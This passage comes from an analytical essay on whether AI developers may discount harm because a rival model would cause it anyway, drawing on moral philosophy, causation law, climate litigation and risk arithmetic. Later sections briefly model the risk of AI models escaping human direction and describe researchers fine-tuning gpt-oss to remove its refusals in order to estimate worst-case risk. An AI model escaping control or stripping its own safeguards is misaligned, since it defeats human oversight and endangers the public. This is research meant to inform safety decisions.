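Norcross kept the word "harm" but argued that whether an act harms depends on which alternative the context picks out. On his view, "A adds 6" and "A adds 2" can both be true, and two people who say them are mistaken only about what the other meant. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary view against him, partly by listing what depends on it, including the Hippocratic Oath and John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Safety frameworks depend on it too. A developer that took Bradley's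 advice could still write one, but it would have to say whether it was promising to reduce the number of victims or only its own part in hurting them.

### The weapons scientist

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), Glover considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber at Belsen, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people don't take the argument seriously in those cases, but anyone who thinks acts should be judged by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

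Glover separates the excuse that someone else would have done it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he rejects with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, troubled by their consciences, they return and each takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has now noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes, by what he calls the principle of divisibility, that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. But this doesn't answer the weapons scientist, because the same weapons get made if the scientist stays at home, whereas a bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers with 100 beans between them.

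Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair version of the question has to describe the act fully. The scientist is proposing that scientists work on weapons only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and if everyone followed that rule, the result would be the same as before. Some philosophers limit what the description may include, so that the test gives a different answer. Glover objects that following these versions can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

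Glover thinks the side effects of the scientist's choice are a better reason to refuse the job. If the scientist refuses, he can look for useful research, which his replacement might never have considered. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him. He can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he will have to lie for years, and the lying may spread to other parts of his life.

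The best consequentialist reply to the charge that the excuse would justify anything is that the excuse covers only whether the weapons get made. Taking the job has other effects, which will often count against it. But Glover admits that they may not always do so. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little hope of other work might do more good by accepting.

A's developer can go through a similar list. It could put its staff to other uses, and withholding A might help it argue for regulation. Releasing A may also change what rivals do. Whether it does is an empirical question, and this effect probably matters more for a famous company than for an obscure chemist. But the side effects could also favour release, so a developer that relies on them has to estimate them, and pointing out that B exists is not enough.

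Many people would refuse the job even if the calculation favored taking it. Glover names their principle after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover objects that others may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He also thinks people confuse admiring the person with approving of the act. We can admire someone who can't bring himself to kill and still think he chose wrongly.

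His objection applies only weakly to the filter that sends three attackers to B. Keeping the filter causes no attacks, so the downsides of A's developer staying uninvolved are the money it spends and the harmless requests it refuses. If these are small, even a strict consequentialist has little reason to object.

Another of Glover's points counts against the developers. Critics say that if everyone accepted consequentialist reasoning, people would use it badly and rationalise whatever suited them. Glover answers that a morality can consistently require its followers to keep some of its conclusions quiet. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, sums up this solution as keeping the idea a secret. A single chemist could keep the excuse secret, but an AI company can't if it puts it in a published safety framework, where every competitor can read and copy it.

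### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job, and his wife's work is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably pursue it more zealously.

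Bernard Williams disagrees with utilitarians, who would think it obvious that George should take the job. He argues that because utilitarians care only about which outcomes occur, they hold a person just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. They therefore cannot account for the ordinary idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams thinks it is absurd to ask him to set that aside because other people's plans have changed which choice leads to the best outcome. Doing so would cut George off from his own convictions, which is what Williams means by an attack on his integrity.

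Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty innocent prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots the other one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not only for the utilitarian's reasons.

The best consequentialist reply is to ask what the people in danger would want. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applies this test to a petrochemical engineer who plans to give away most of her salary. If she refuses the job, someone else will do it and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off, so the potential victims of climate change would all ask her to accept if they were well informed. The people whom George's weapons might kill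 would presumably also want him to take his job, since they would prefer a reluctant chemist to a zealous one.

MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but argues that most people are not in George's position. They may have no deep commitment against the work, or their commitment may rest on a mistake. Someone who opposes oil companies because she cares about the climate should change her mind if working for one would help the climate more. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm and used the money to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

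People who apply MacAskill's argument to AI tend to leave out its limits. It concerns only what someone has most altruistic reason to do, not what they are obliged to do or what they have most reason to do overall. It excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing, even if someone else would take the job. It also assumes that the engineer harms the same people as her replacement would have. If a financial trader's bets hurt different people than her replacement's would have, some victims are worse off because of her, and MacAskill then requires the benefits to be much larger than the harm. A's release could easily change who gets hurt, because attackers who get help sooner, or in a different form, may choose different targets.

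80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later played down the argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Employers sometimes can't find anyone else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. If you take the job, the person who would have had it is free to do something else. 80,000 Hours added that most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences give further reasons not to take a harmful job.

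A more basic difference between George and A's developer is that George fills a vacancy. The laboratory will employ only one chemist, so hiring George keeps the zealous man out. A's release doesn't keep B off the market. If only one model could be released, harm would be 16 whichever company supplied it, and A would add nothing. In the example both are released and harm is 18, so A adds 2. A developer that says "someone else would have done it" usually means that someone else will do it too, which is a weaker excuse because the developer's own release can still add to the harm.

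The comparison with George is better if A draws customers away from B, or persuades B's owner that its own model isn't worth selling. But the developer has to show that this happens. A also has to be less dangerous than B, since George's colleague wants him in the post because he would do less damage than the other candidate. If A is exactly as dangerous as B, the people at risk have no reason to want A released, and the benefits have to come from somewhere else, such as useful products or profit.

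The argument from integrity applies even less well to a company, since it is about a person's life and convictions. A company can have a founding mission, but only its employees can be alienated from themselves. An engineer who joined to make AI safer may be in much the same position as George when the company decides to match a careless rival.

### Whether a rival's wrongdoing belongs in the baseline

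So far the baseline has been whatever would in fact have happened. Some philosophers instead use a moralised baseline, which is what would have happened if other people had behaved as they should. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) describes a slave owner who beats a slave every day and says he will skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This looks like a generous offer compared with an ordinary day, but it is a threat compared with how the owner is morally required to behave. Most people see it as a threat, because the owner shouldn't be able to improve his position by pointing to his own cruelty.

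For AI, a moralised baseline would leave out anything a rival had no right to release. If releasing B without safeguards is wrong, A's developer has to compare A with a world where B is absent or properly protected. If B is absent, A adds 6. If B was acceptable as released, it stays in the baseline, and A adds 2. This seems to fit ordinary moral judgement. We let people take account of the weather and each other's legitimate plans, but we are suspicious when they take advantage of someone else's crime.

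The rule can't decide which releases are acceptable. Suppose a release is permissible only if it adds no more than 3 units of harm to a world in which the other developer does only what is permissible. If both releases are permissible, each adds 2 units to the harm the other causes, which is consistent with both being permissible. If both are impermissible, each adds 6 units to a world without the other, which is consistent with both being impermissible. Because the rule fits either answer, it needs a separate standard for judging B, such as a fixed baseline or a limit on the joint total. A moralised baseline explains why a rival's misconduct might not count, but someone has to establish the misconduct by other means.

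What a rival has done also differs from what it would do. If B's owner has already let people download B, A's developer can't undo that. But if B's owner hasn't released B and would do so if A stayed off the market, nothing bad has happened yet. B's owner still has a choice, and A's developer is excusing its own release by predicting that somebody else would do wrong later.

English judges have drawn a similar line when working out compensation. In *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1961), a driver hit a Rolls-Royce, and the Court of Appeal held that he didn't have to pay for a respray because the car already needed one after an earlier collision. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and before the case came to trial a robber shot the man in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The driver argued that his liability should end with the shooting, because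 the man would have lost the use of the leg anyway. The House of Lords disagreed, and the driver had to go on paying for the original injury.

In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), however, a worker whose employer had negligently injured his back later developed an unrelated spinal disease that would have stopped him working anyway. The House of Lords ended the employer's liability from the point when the disease disabled him. Together, the two later cases include natural illness in the baseline but exclude a later crime, which is close to a moralised baseline. The judges in *Jobling* were uneasy about this contrast and criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, so it would be rash to base a general principle on the contrast.

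Even if B is released first, A's developer isn't quite in the position of the driver who escaped paying for the respray. The Rolls-Royce was already damaged, but the four people who will be attacked are still unharmed when B comes out. B's release puts them in danger, but that danger may still be averted.

### How courts find a cause when there is a spare one

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This is the same counterfactual test, and it fails in the same cases. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. Under this test, the owner gets nothing from either, even though both wronged her.

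The best-known repair is the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the legal scholar Richard Wright named it in 1985. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. Each fire, combined with dry timber and wind, was enough to burn the house. The timber and wind would not have been enough without a fire, so each fire was a cause.

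For the three preempted victims, the set includes the attacker's intention, his materials and the instructions he got from A. Without those instructions, the set is incomplete, so A's help was a cause of the attack. B's help was not a cause, because the attacker never asked for it and the conditions for an attack using B were never all in place. The NESS test therefore gives the same count as the causal account, 5 for A and 3 for B, and what B would have done is no defence.

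The UK Supreme Court went further in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which considered whether insurers had to pay businesses that closed during the Covid pandemic. The policies covered losses from cases of disease near the premises, and insurers argued that the government would have closed everything even without those local cases. The judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the bus to fall. The court likewise treated each case of the disease as an equally effective cause of the closures. The ruling was about insurance contracts, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a negligence claim against an AI company.

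Other courts have kept the ordinary test even where the result is hard to like. In *Burrage v United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold him. Experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court held that a law imposing a longer sentence when death "results from" a drug normally requires proof that the victim would have lived without the drug. It did not decide whether the same proof is required when the drug would have been enough to kill by itself. Judges seem more willing to relax the test to compensate a victim than to lengthen a prison sentence.

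### Asbestos and the missing proof

Asbestos cases raise a different problem, because nobody can tell whose asbestos did the damage. In *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), an American insulation worker had handled several manufacturers' products over more than thirty years. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers and allowed each to be held liable for the whole injury, because the jury could find that each had contributed substantially and nobody could divide the injury among them.

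The English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) concerned mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and medical evidence couldn't establish whose fibres had caused the disease. Every employer would have escaped liability under the ordinary test of causation, so the House of Lords allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it ruled that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months, in the Compensation Act 2006. A victim can now recover full compensation from one responsible employer, which can then try to collect from the others.

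In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a worker's exposure to asbestos at one factory had raised her risk of illness by about 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. Her employer was still liable for the whole illness. A company that reports a small marginal risk shouldn't assume it would owe only a small share of the damages.

AI developers could face the same problem of proof. If an attacker used an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no record of what he asked it, and if he used A and B together, it may be impossible to say which one mattered. But an asbestos employer did expose the worker. If the attacker never used B, its developer is like an employer whose factory the victim never entered, and would not be liable under either *Borel* or *Fairchild*.

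AI misuse also involves another person's free decision. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else, because the user, an informed adult, chose to inject it. A developer would probably argue that the attacker's decision breaks the chain of causation in the same way. The argument is stronger for a general chatbot that someone misused in an unexpected way than for a model whose developer had predicted the misuse in its own safety tests, because it can be negligent not to guard against what other people will foreseeably do.

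### Coal, oil and the market

Fossil fuel companies have long argued that if they don't dig up the coal, somebody else will. Lawyers call this argument market substitution, and it is probably the closest courts have come to the dispute about AI baselines.

The US Bureau of Land Management approved four leases covering about 2 billion tons of coal in Wyoming. It assumed that refusing them would make no real difference to emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from other mines. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court called that assumption irrational, because taking so much coal off the market would raise its price and lead people to buy less. The court ordered a new analysis but left the leases in place. The ruling does not prevent agencies from counting substitution if they estimate it properly.

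In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the Australian judge Brian Preston refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales. The company had argued that steelmakers would buy their coal elsewhere. Preston found no certainty that other mines would open to replace Rocky Hill. He added that an unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical project might cause the same one. He also had local planning and social reasons for refusing, so the decision didn't rest on the climate argument alone.

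*State of the Netherlands v Urgenda* (2019) is often cited alongside these mine and oil well cases, though it concerned a whole country's emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut national emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government pointed out that the Netherlands produces a tiny share of the world's emissions. The court answered that each country has to do its part, that other countries' failures are no excuse, and that no reduction is negligible. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights likewise rejected the argument that one state's efforts would make too little difference to matter. It did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided but for the state's failure.

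Later courts have mostly been sceptical of perfect substitution. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), an American agency had claimed that an Arctic oil project would slightly lower emissions because, without it, the oil would come from dirtier sources. An appeals court rejected the estimate because it left out changes in foreign oil consumption. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that planners must assess the emissions from burning a new well's oil. The leading judgment cited a United Nations estimate that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. The High Court in London relied on *Finch* that September when it quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, holding that the assumption of no net increase in emissions was legally flawed.

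Companies and governments have also won. In May 2024 an Australian federal appeals court upheld the environment minister's handling of two coal mine extensions. She had accepted that other coal would probably replace theirs, and the court reviewed only whether her decision was lawful, not whether she was right about the market. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned an order that Shell cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45%. The court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit emissions. But Shell could have met the target by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and the court thought other sellers would then take over those sales, with no benefit to the climate. The environmental group Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

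The US Supreme Court made challenges like the one over the Wyoming leases harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), though it didn't rule on substitution. It told judges to defer to agencies about how far an environmental review should go. It held that a review of a new railway in Utah didn't have to cover the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

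The analogy with AI holds where these judges asked for evidence. A developer that says its rival would cause the same harm is making a factual claim, and it should have to estimate how much of the harm the rival would replace. The two-model example falls within the range in *Finch*. B would cause 4 of the 6 units of harm that A adds on its own, so withholding A could prevent a third of that harm.

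The economics of chatbots may be quite different from those of coal. Perfect substitution is a poor assumption for coal, because what one power station burns isn't available to another, and losing a mine pushes up the price. A chatbot can answer one more attacker at almost no cost, and a higher subscription fee is unlikely to deter someone planning a massacre. Substitution could therefore be nearly perfect for an attacker who needs instructions that B gives just as well. The assumption is also poor for harms that grow with ordinary use. Williams and colleagues give the example of damage to users' mental health, which is likely to increase with the number of people exposed to risky models.

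The Dutch court's remark that no reduction is negligible doesn't carry over to AI releases either. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total whoever emits it, while a second copy of the same dangerous instructions may add nothing. The court's refusal to let one party's failure excuse another's does carry over.

### Wrong, to blame, or liable to pay

Someone who asks whether the developer is excused may be asking whether the release was wrong, whether the developer deserves blame for it, or whether the developer owes the victims money. These questions can have different answers, and much of the disagreement about replaceability comes from treating them as one.

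*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910) shows how someone can owe compensation without having acted wrongly. A crew sensibly kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found no fault with the crew but made the ship's owner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. By analogy, A's developer might be right to release A because its benefits are large and B exists anyway, and still have to compensate the people whose attackers used A. Requiring compensation would be a choice about who should bear the losses, and current law would not necessarily require it.

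The alternative can affect damages even when it doesn't affect causation. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's live wire and was electrocuted. Without the wire, he would probably have fallen to his death or been badly hurt. The New Hampshire Supreme Court allowed the claim, but said that if he would have died in the fall anyway, the company had deprived him of little more than the few moments he had left. On that approach, the three victims' claims against A's developer could be worth very little. *Baker* supports the opposite result when the other cause is someone else's wrongdoing, as it would be if B's release was reckless.

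Blame depends on what the developer knew and why it acted. Suppose it releases A without checking what rivals offer, and by luck B already makes A redundant. The release may have made nothing worse, but the developer deserves as much blame as if B hadn't existed. Now suppose a second developer checks carefully and finds strong evidence that B will come out within a week, but B's owner unexpectedly cancels. Even though A then adds 6 to the harm instead of the expected 2, this developer is less to blame than the careless one.

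Copying the rest of the industry is a weak defence against blame. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The American judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what ordinary prudence requires, so common practice did not excuse the owner. An AI company that drops a cheap and effective filter because its competitors have none would have a similarly weak defence, at least against blame for harm to victims the filter would have protected.

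Whether the release was wrong is the hardest of the three questions because the answer depends on which moral theory one holds. A consequentialist who is certain about B will count only the 2 victims and weigh them against A's benefits. Someone who thinks we are specially responsible for what we do will count the 5 whose attackers used A, and may want the filter even if it saves only 2 of them. Both can agree about those 2, and should ask how the developer became so certain about B.

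There is more agreement about who should pay, because the victims have to be considered together. If each developer pays only for the harm that would not have happened without its model, each compensates two victims and the other four get nothing. If each pays for the attacks its model actually assisted, A's developer compensates five victims and B's compensates three, which covers all eight.

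## How much one more release adds when similar models exist

In the two-model example, which uses invented numbers, releasing A when B already exists adds 2 units of harm a year instead of 6. A real developer that wants to say its release adds little harm has to estimate that added amount for its own model, and it usually starts from a rival's model with similar test scores and weaker safeguards. Similar scores alone don't show that the release adds little, because two models that are equally good at a task may still reach different people.

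### Three steps

Williams and colleagues break the claim into three steps. The developer must show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's model is less well protected, and that weaker safeguards on its own model therefore wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk.

The second step is easy to get wrong because different techniques can give the same protection. If one company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and another filters its model's answers, a tester who looks only for refusals may conclude that the second company's model has no safeguards. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

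If a developer is 80% sure of each of the three steps and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even 80% may be too high. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can make a company overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

Testing models with their safeguards on can also be misleading. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with the model's size. Two models that look alike in such tests may differ a good deal once someone removes the safeguards.

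A developer that gets through the first two steps still has the third, and there the answer depends on the kind of harm.

### A thousand would-be misusers

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use AI for some harmful task. Without a model, 0.1% of them succeed, and with either of two similar models, 0.5% succeed. If the new release were the only model and all 1,000 people used it, it would add 4 expected successes a year, raising the total from 1 to 5.

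Now suppose 700 of them already use the rival's model. The new release changes nothing for those people. It gives the other 300 an extra 0.4 percentage points:

*300 × 0.4% = 1.2 additional successes a year*

With *n* people already using the rival's model, the release adds (1,000 − *n*) × 0.4%.

| Already using the rival's model | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
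| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 700 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 900 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

At 700, the release adds 30% of what it would have added alone, which is close to A's 2 out of 6. It adds almost nothing only if it arrives when nearly everyone who wants to do harm already has the rival's model.

The 700 should include everyone who would use the rival's model if the new one were not released, so it isn't quite a market share. If half of the remaining 300 would have used the rival's model straight away, the release adds only 0.6.

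Williams and colleagues give three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay at the same level when a company lowers its safeguards to match a rival's. Each condition relates to a number in the example.

The first is awareness. Would-be misusers have to know that the rival's model can help them, and Williams and colleagues call this questionable. Somebody who doesn't know which model is most dangerous may simply use the most famous one, even if it is less capable. A well-known company's release could therefore add a lot although an obscure rival offers something better. (A developer that publicly names the rival's model to justify its own release also does something to cure the ignorance.)

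They also question whether switching is easy enough. It probably is in most cases, but moving from a chatbot on a website to a downloaded model can take hardware and skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes a similar point about the largest open-weight models, which need so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the added risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. It also explains that this barrier can fall, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users to download. The number of people who can't use the rival's model might then drop from 300 to 50 in a week without either developer doing anything.

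The third condition is that nobody gains by using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models can have different strengths. If access to both raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 0.6%, the 700 people who already had the rival's model account for 0.7 additional successes, and the release adds 1.9 instead of 1.2. Even in the last row of the table, where everyone already uses the rival's model, the release would add 1 success. A new model that is better than the old one has a similar effect. If it gives everybody a 0.6% chance, it adds 2.2 successes, raising the total from 3.8 to 6.

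Williams and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests other factors to add. Its method multiplies the number of people or groups attempting an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The example so far has changed only the chance of success. If a cheaper or more convenient model attracts another 100 people, they add 0.5 expected successes. If it lets all 1,000 people try twice a year instead of once, expected successes reach about 10. The release has then added about 6, more than it would have added with no rival in the original example. A developer that shows only that its model is no more capable than a rival's hasn't addressed the possible increase in people or attempts.

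### Accidents and loss of control

People who want to misuse a model look for whichever one will help. But a person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for bad advice, and wouldn't have switched to a more dangerous chatbot if theirs had been safer.

Suppose a company has 20 million users, and its safeguards keep serious accidents to one per million users a year, or 20 in all. A rival with 50 million users and no such safeguards has ten times the accident rate, so it causes 500. If the company drops its safeguards to match, its own accidents rise to 200. That injures 180 more people, regardless of whether the rival causes 5,000 accidents or none. Williams and colleagues group assisting suicide attempts and bad health advice with damage to users' mental health, as harms that grow with additional deployments. They think harms from the way AI reshapes institutions and incentives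 might grow this way too.

The harm added by a wholly new release is harder to estimate, because it depends on where the users come from, something companies do at least try to find out. If an equally unsafe new model takes all of its 20 million users from the rival, the total stays at 500, but if none of those users had tried a chatbot before, the total rises by 200.

Another model might also prevent some accidents. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when many applications depend on one model, they can all fail together. They add that open models may reduce this danger because people can adapt them in different ways. The benefit depends on differences between the models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that flaws in a few widely used open models spread to everything built on them, and that the original developer can't make anyone install a fix.

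Loss-of-control risk adds up across models in much the same way. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human direction, and note that a second one could double the risk. With *k* such independent models, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. The tenth model still adds about 0.91 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, because the other nine staying under control wouldn't stop it from escaping. In the misuse example, a tenth similar model would add almost nothing once the first nine had reached everyone.

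Another copy adds less than this if all the models share a flaw. Williams and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which several escaped models make one another harder to control. Nobody has data on either case. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* omits loss of control because it finds no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases the danger compared with keeping them closed. That is a reason not to single out open-weight models, but it doesn't show that later releases add less risk than the first.

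### The control group is a baseline

Uplift, the extra chance of success that a model gives, is the only number in the misuse example that an experiment can measure directly. The baseline in such an experiment is whatever the control group is allowed to use.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone through tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a control group that could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 could also use the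 leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

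The trial gives weak evidence about small effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they were novices using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

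One group in the trial had three companies' models and the other had none, so the trial estimated something like the joint effect of A and B in the two-model example, measured from a world without either. It didn't estimate what any one company added. But if access to more models never makes people worse at a task, no single company's models can have added more than all three companies' did together, so the upper figure of 2.62 also applies to each company.

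To learn what one release adds, an experimenter would give the control group the rivals' models. The most informative design has four groups:

- internet only;
- internet and model A;
- internet and model B;
- internet and both models.

These groups match the four cases in the two-model example, where harm is 10, 16, 16 and 18. Subtracting the third group's result from the fourth's gives what A adds when B exists, and subtracting the first's from the second's gives what A would add alone. A single trial would therefore provide both the number used by people who favour a fixed baseline and the one used by people who count rivals.

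A trial comparing a new model with its close rivals would also be very expensive. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. If the rivals' models already bring the control group to 9% and the new one raises that to 10%, the trial needs about 13,500 in each group. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group and needed a laboratory for eight weeks. A trial against close rivals will therefore nearly always find no significant difference, even if one exists, and a developer shouldn't present that result as proof that its release adds nothing.

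The experimenter also has to decide how to supply the rivals' models. Giving them to the control group means that participants don't have to find out the models exist, and it removes most of the effort of switching. Williams and colleagues doubt that people are aware of rival models and can switch to them easily, and outside the laboratory some people would never have found the rival's model. A trial that hands out rival models would therefore underestimate what a famous new release adds, while one that blocks every model overestimates it.

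### OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss

Since trials of this size aren't feasible, developers compare test scores. The most detailed public example concerns gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so testing the version that still refuses harmful requests would have shown little about what determined attackers could do. In the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They retrained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

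OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, the retrained model was generally the strongest of the open models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on a second, indistinguishable from all three other open models on a third, and clearly better than them only on the fourth. It beat o3 by one point on one of these tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test,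 and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They say the findings contributed to the decision to go ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. OpenAI therefore relied on findings about both the model's own level of danger and how it compared with rival models.

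The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. For the biology tests, though, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what someone might get out of the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts. For an attacker who couldn't do that, gpt-oss added more than the comparison with o3 suggests.

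The baseline changed while OpenAI was still measuring it, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so its outside tests cover only one of the three competing open models.

Wallace and colleagues also admit that some results vary by several points by chance, that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and that they considered only scores. A model that is easier to run or retrain, or that makes fewer things up, might add more risk than its scores suggest. In the example of 1,000 misusers, OpenAI's comparison helps show whether the new model would raise the 0.5%, but not whether 300 people or 30 lack the rival's model.

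Their last warning is about risk creep, which they say is a reason for open-weight developers to consider absolute risk too. Gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for every later open-weight release.

### How long a new model stays ahead

A leading developer can't cite an equally capable model when it releases its own, but it may expect one soon. Estimates of how soon differ depending on who measures.

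Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

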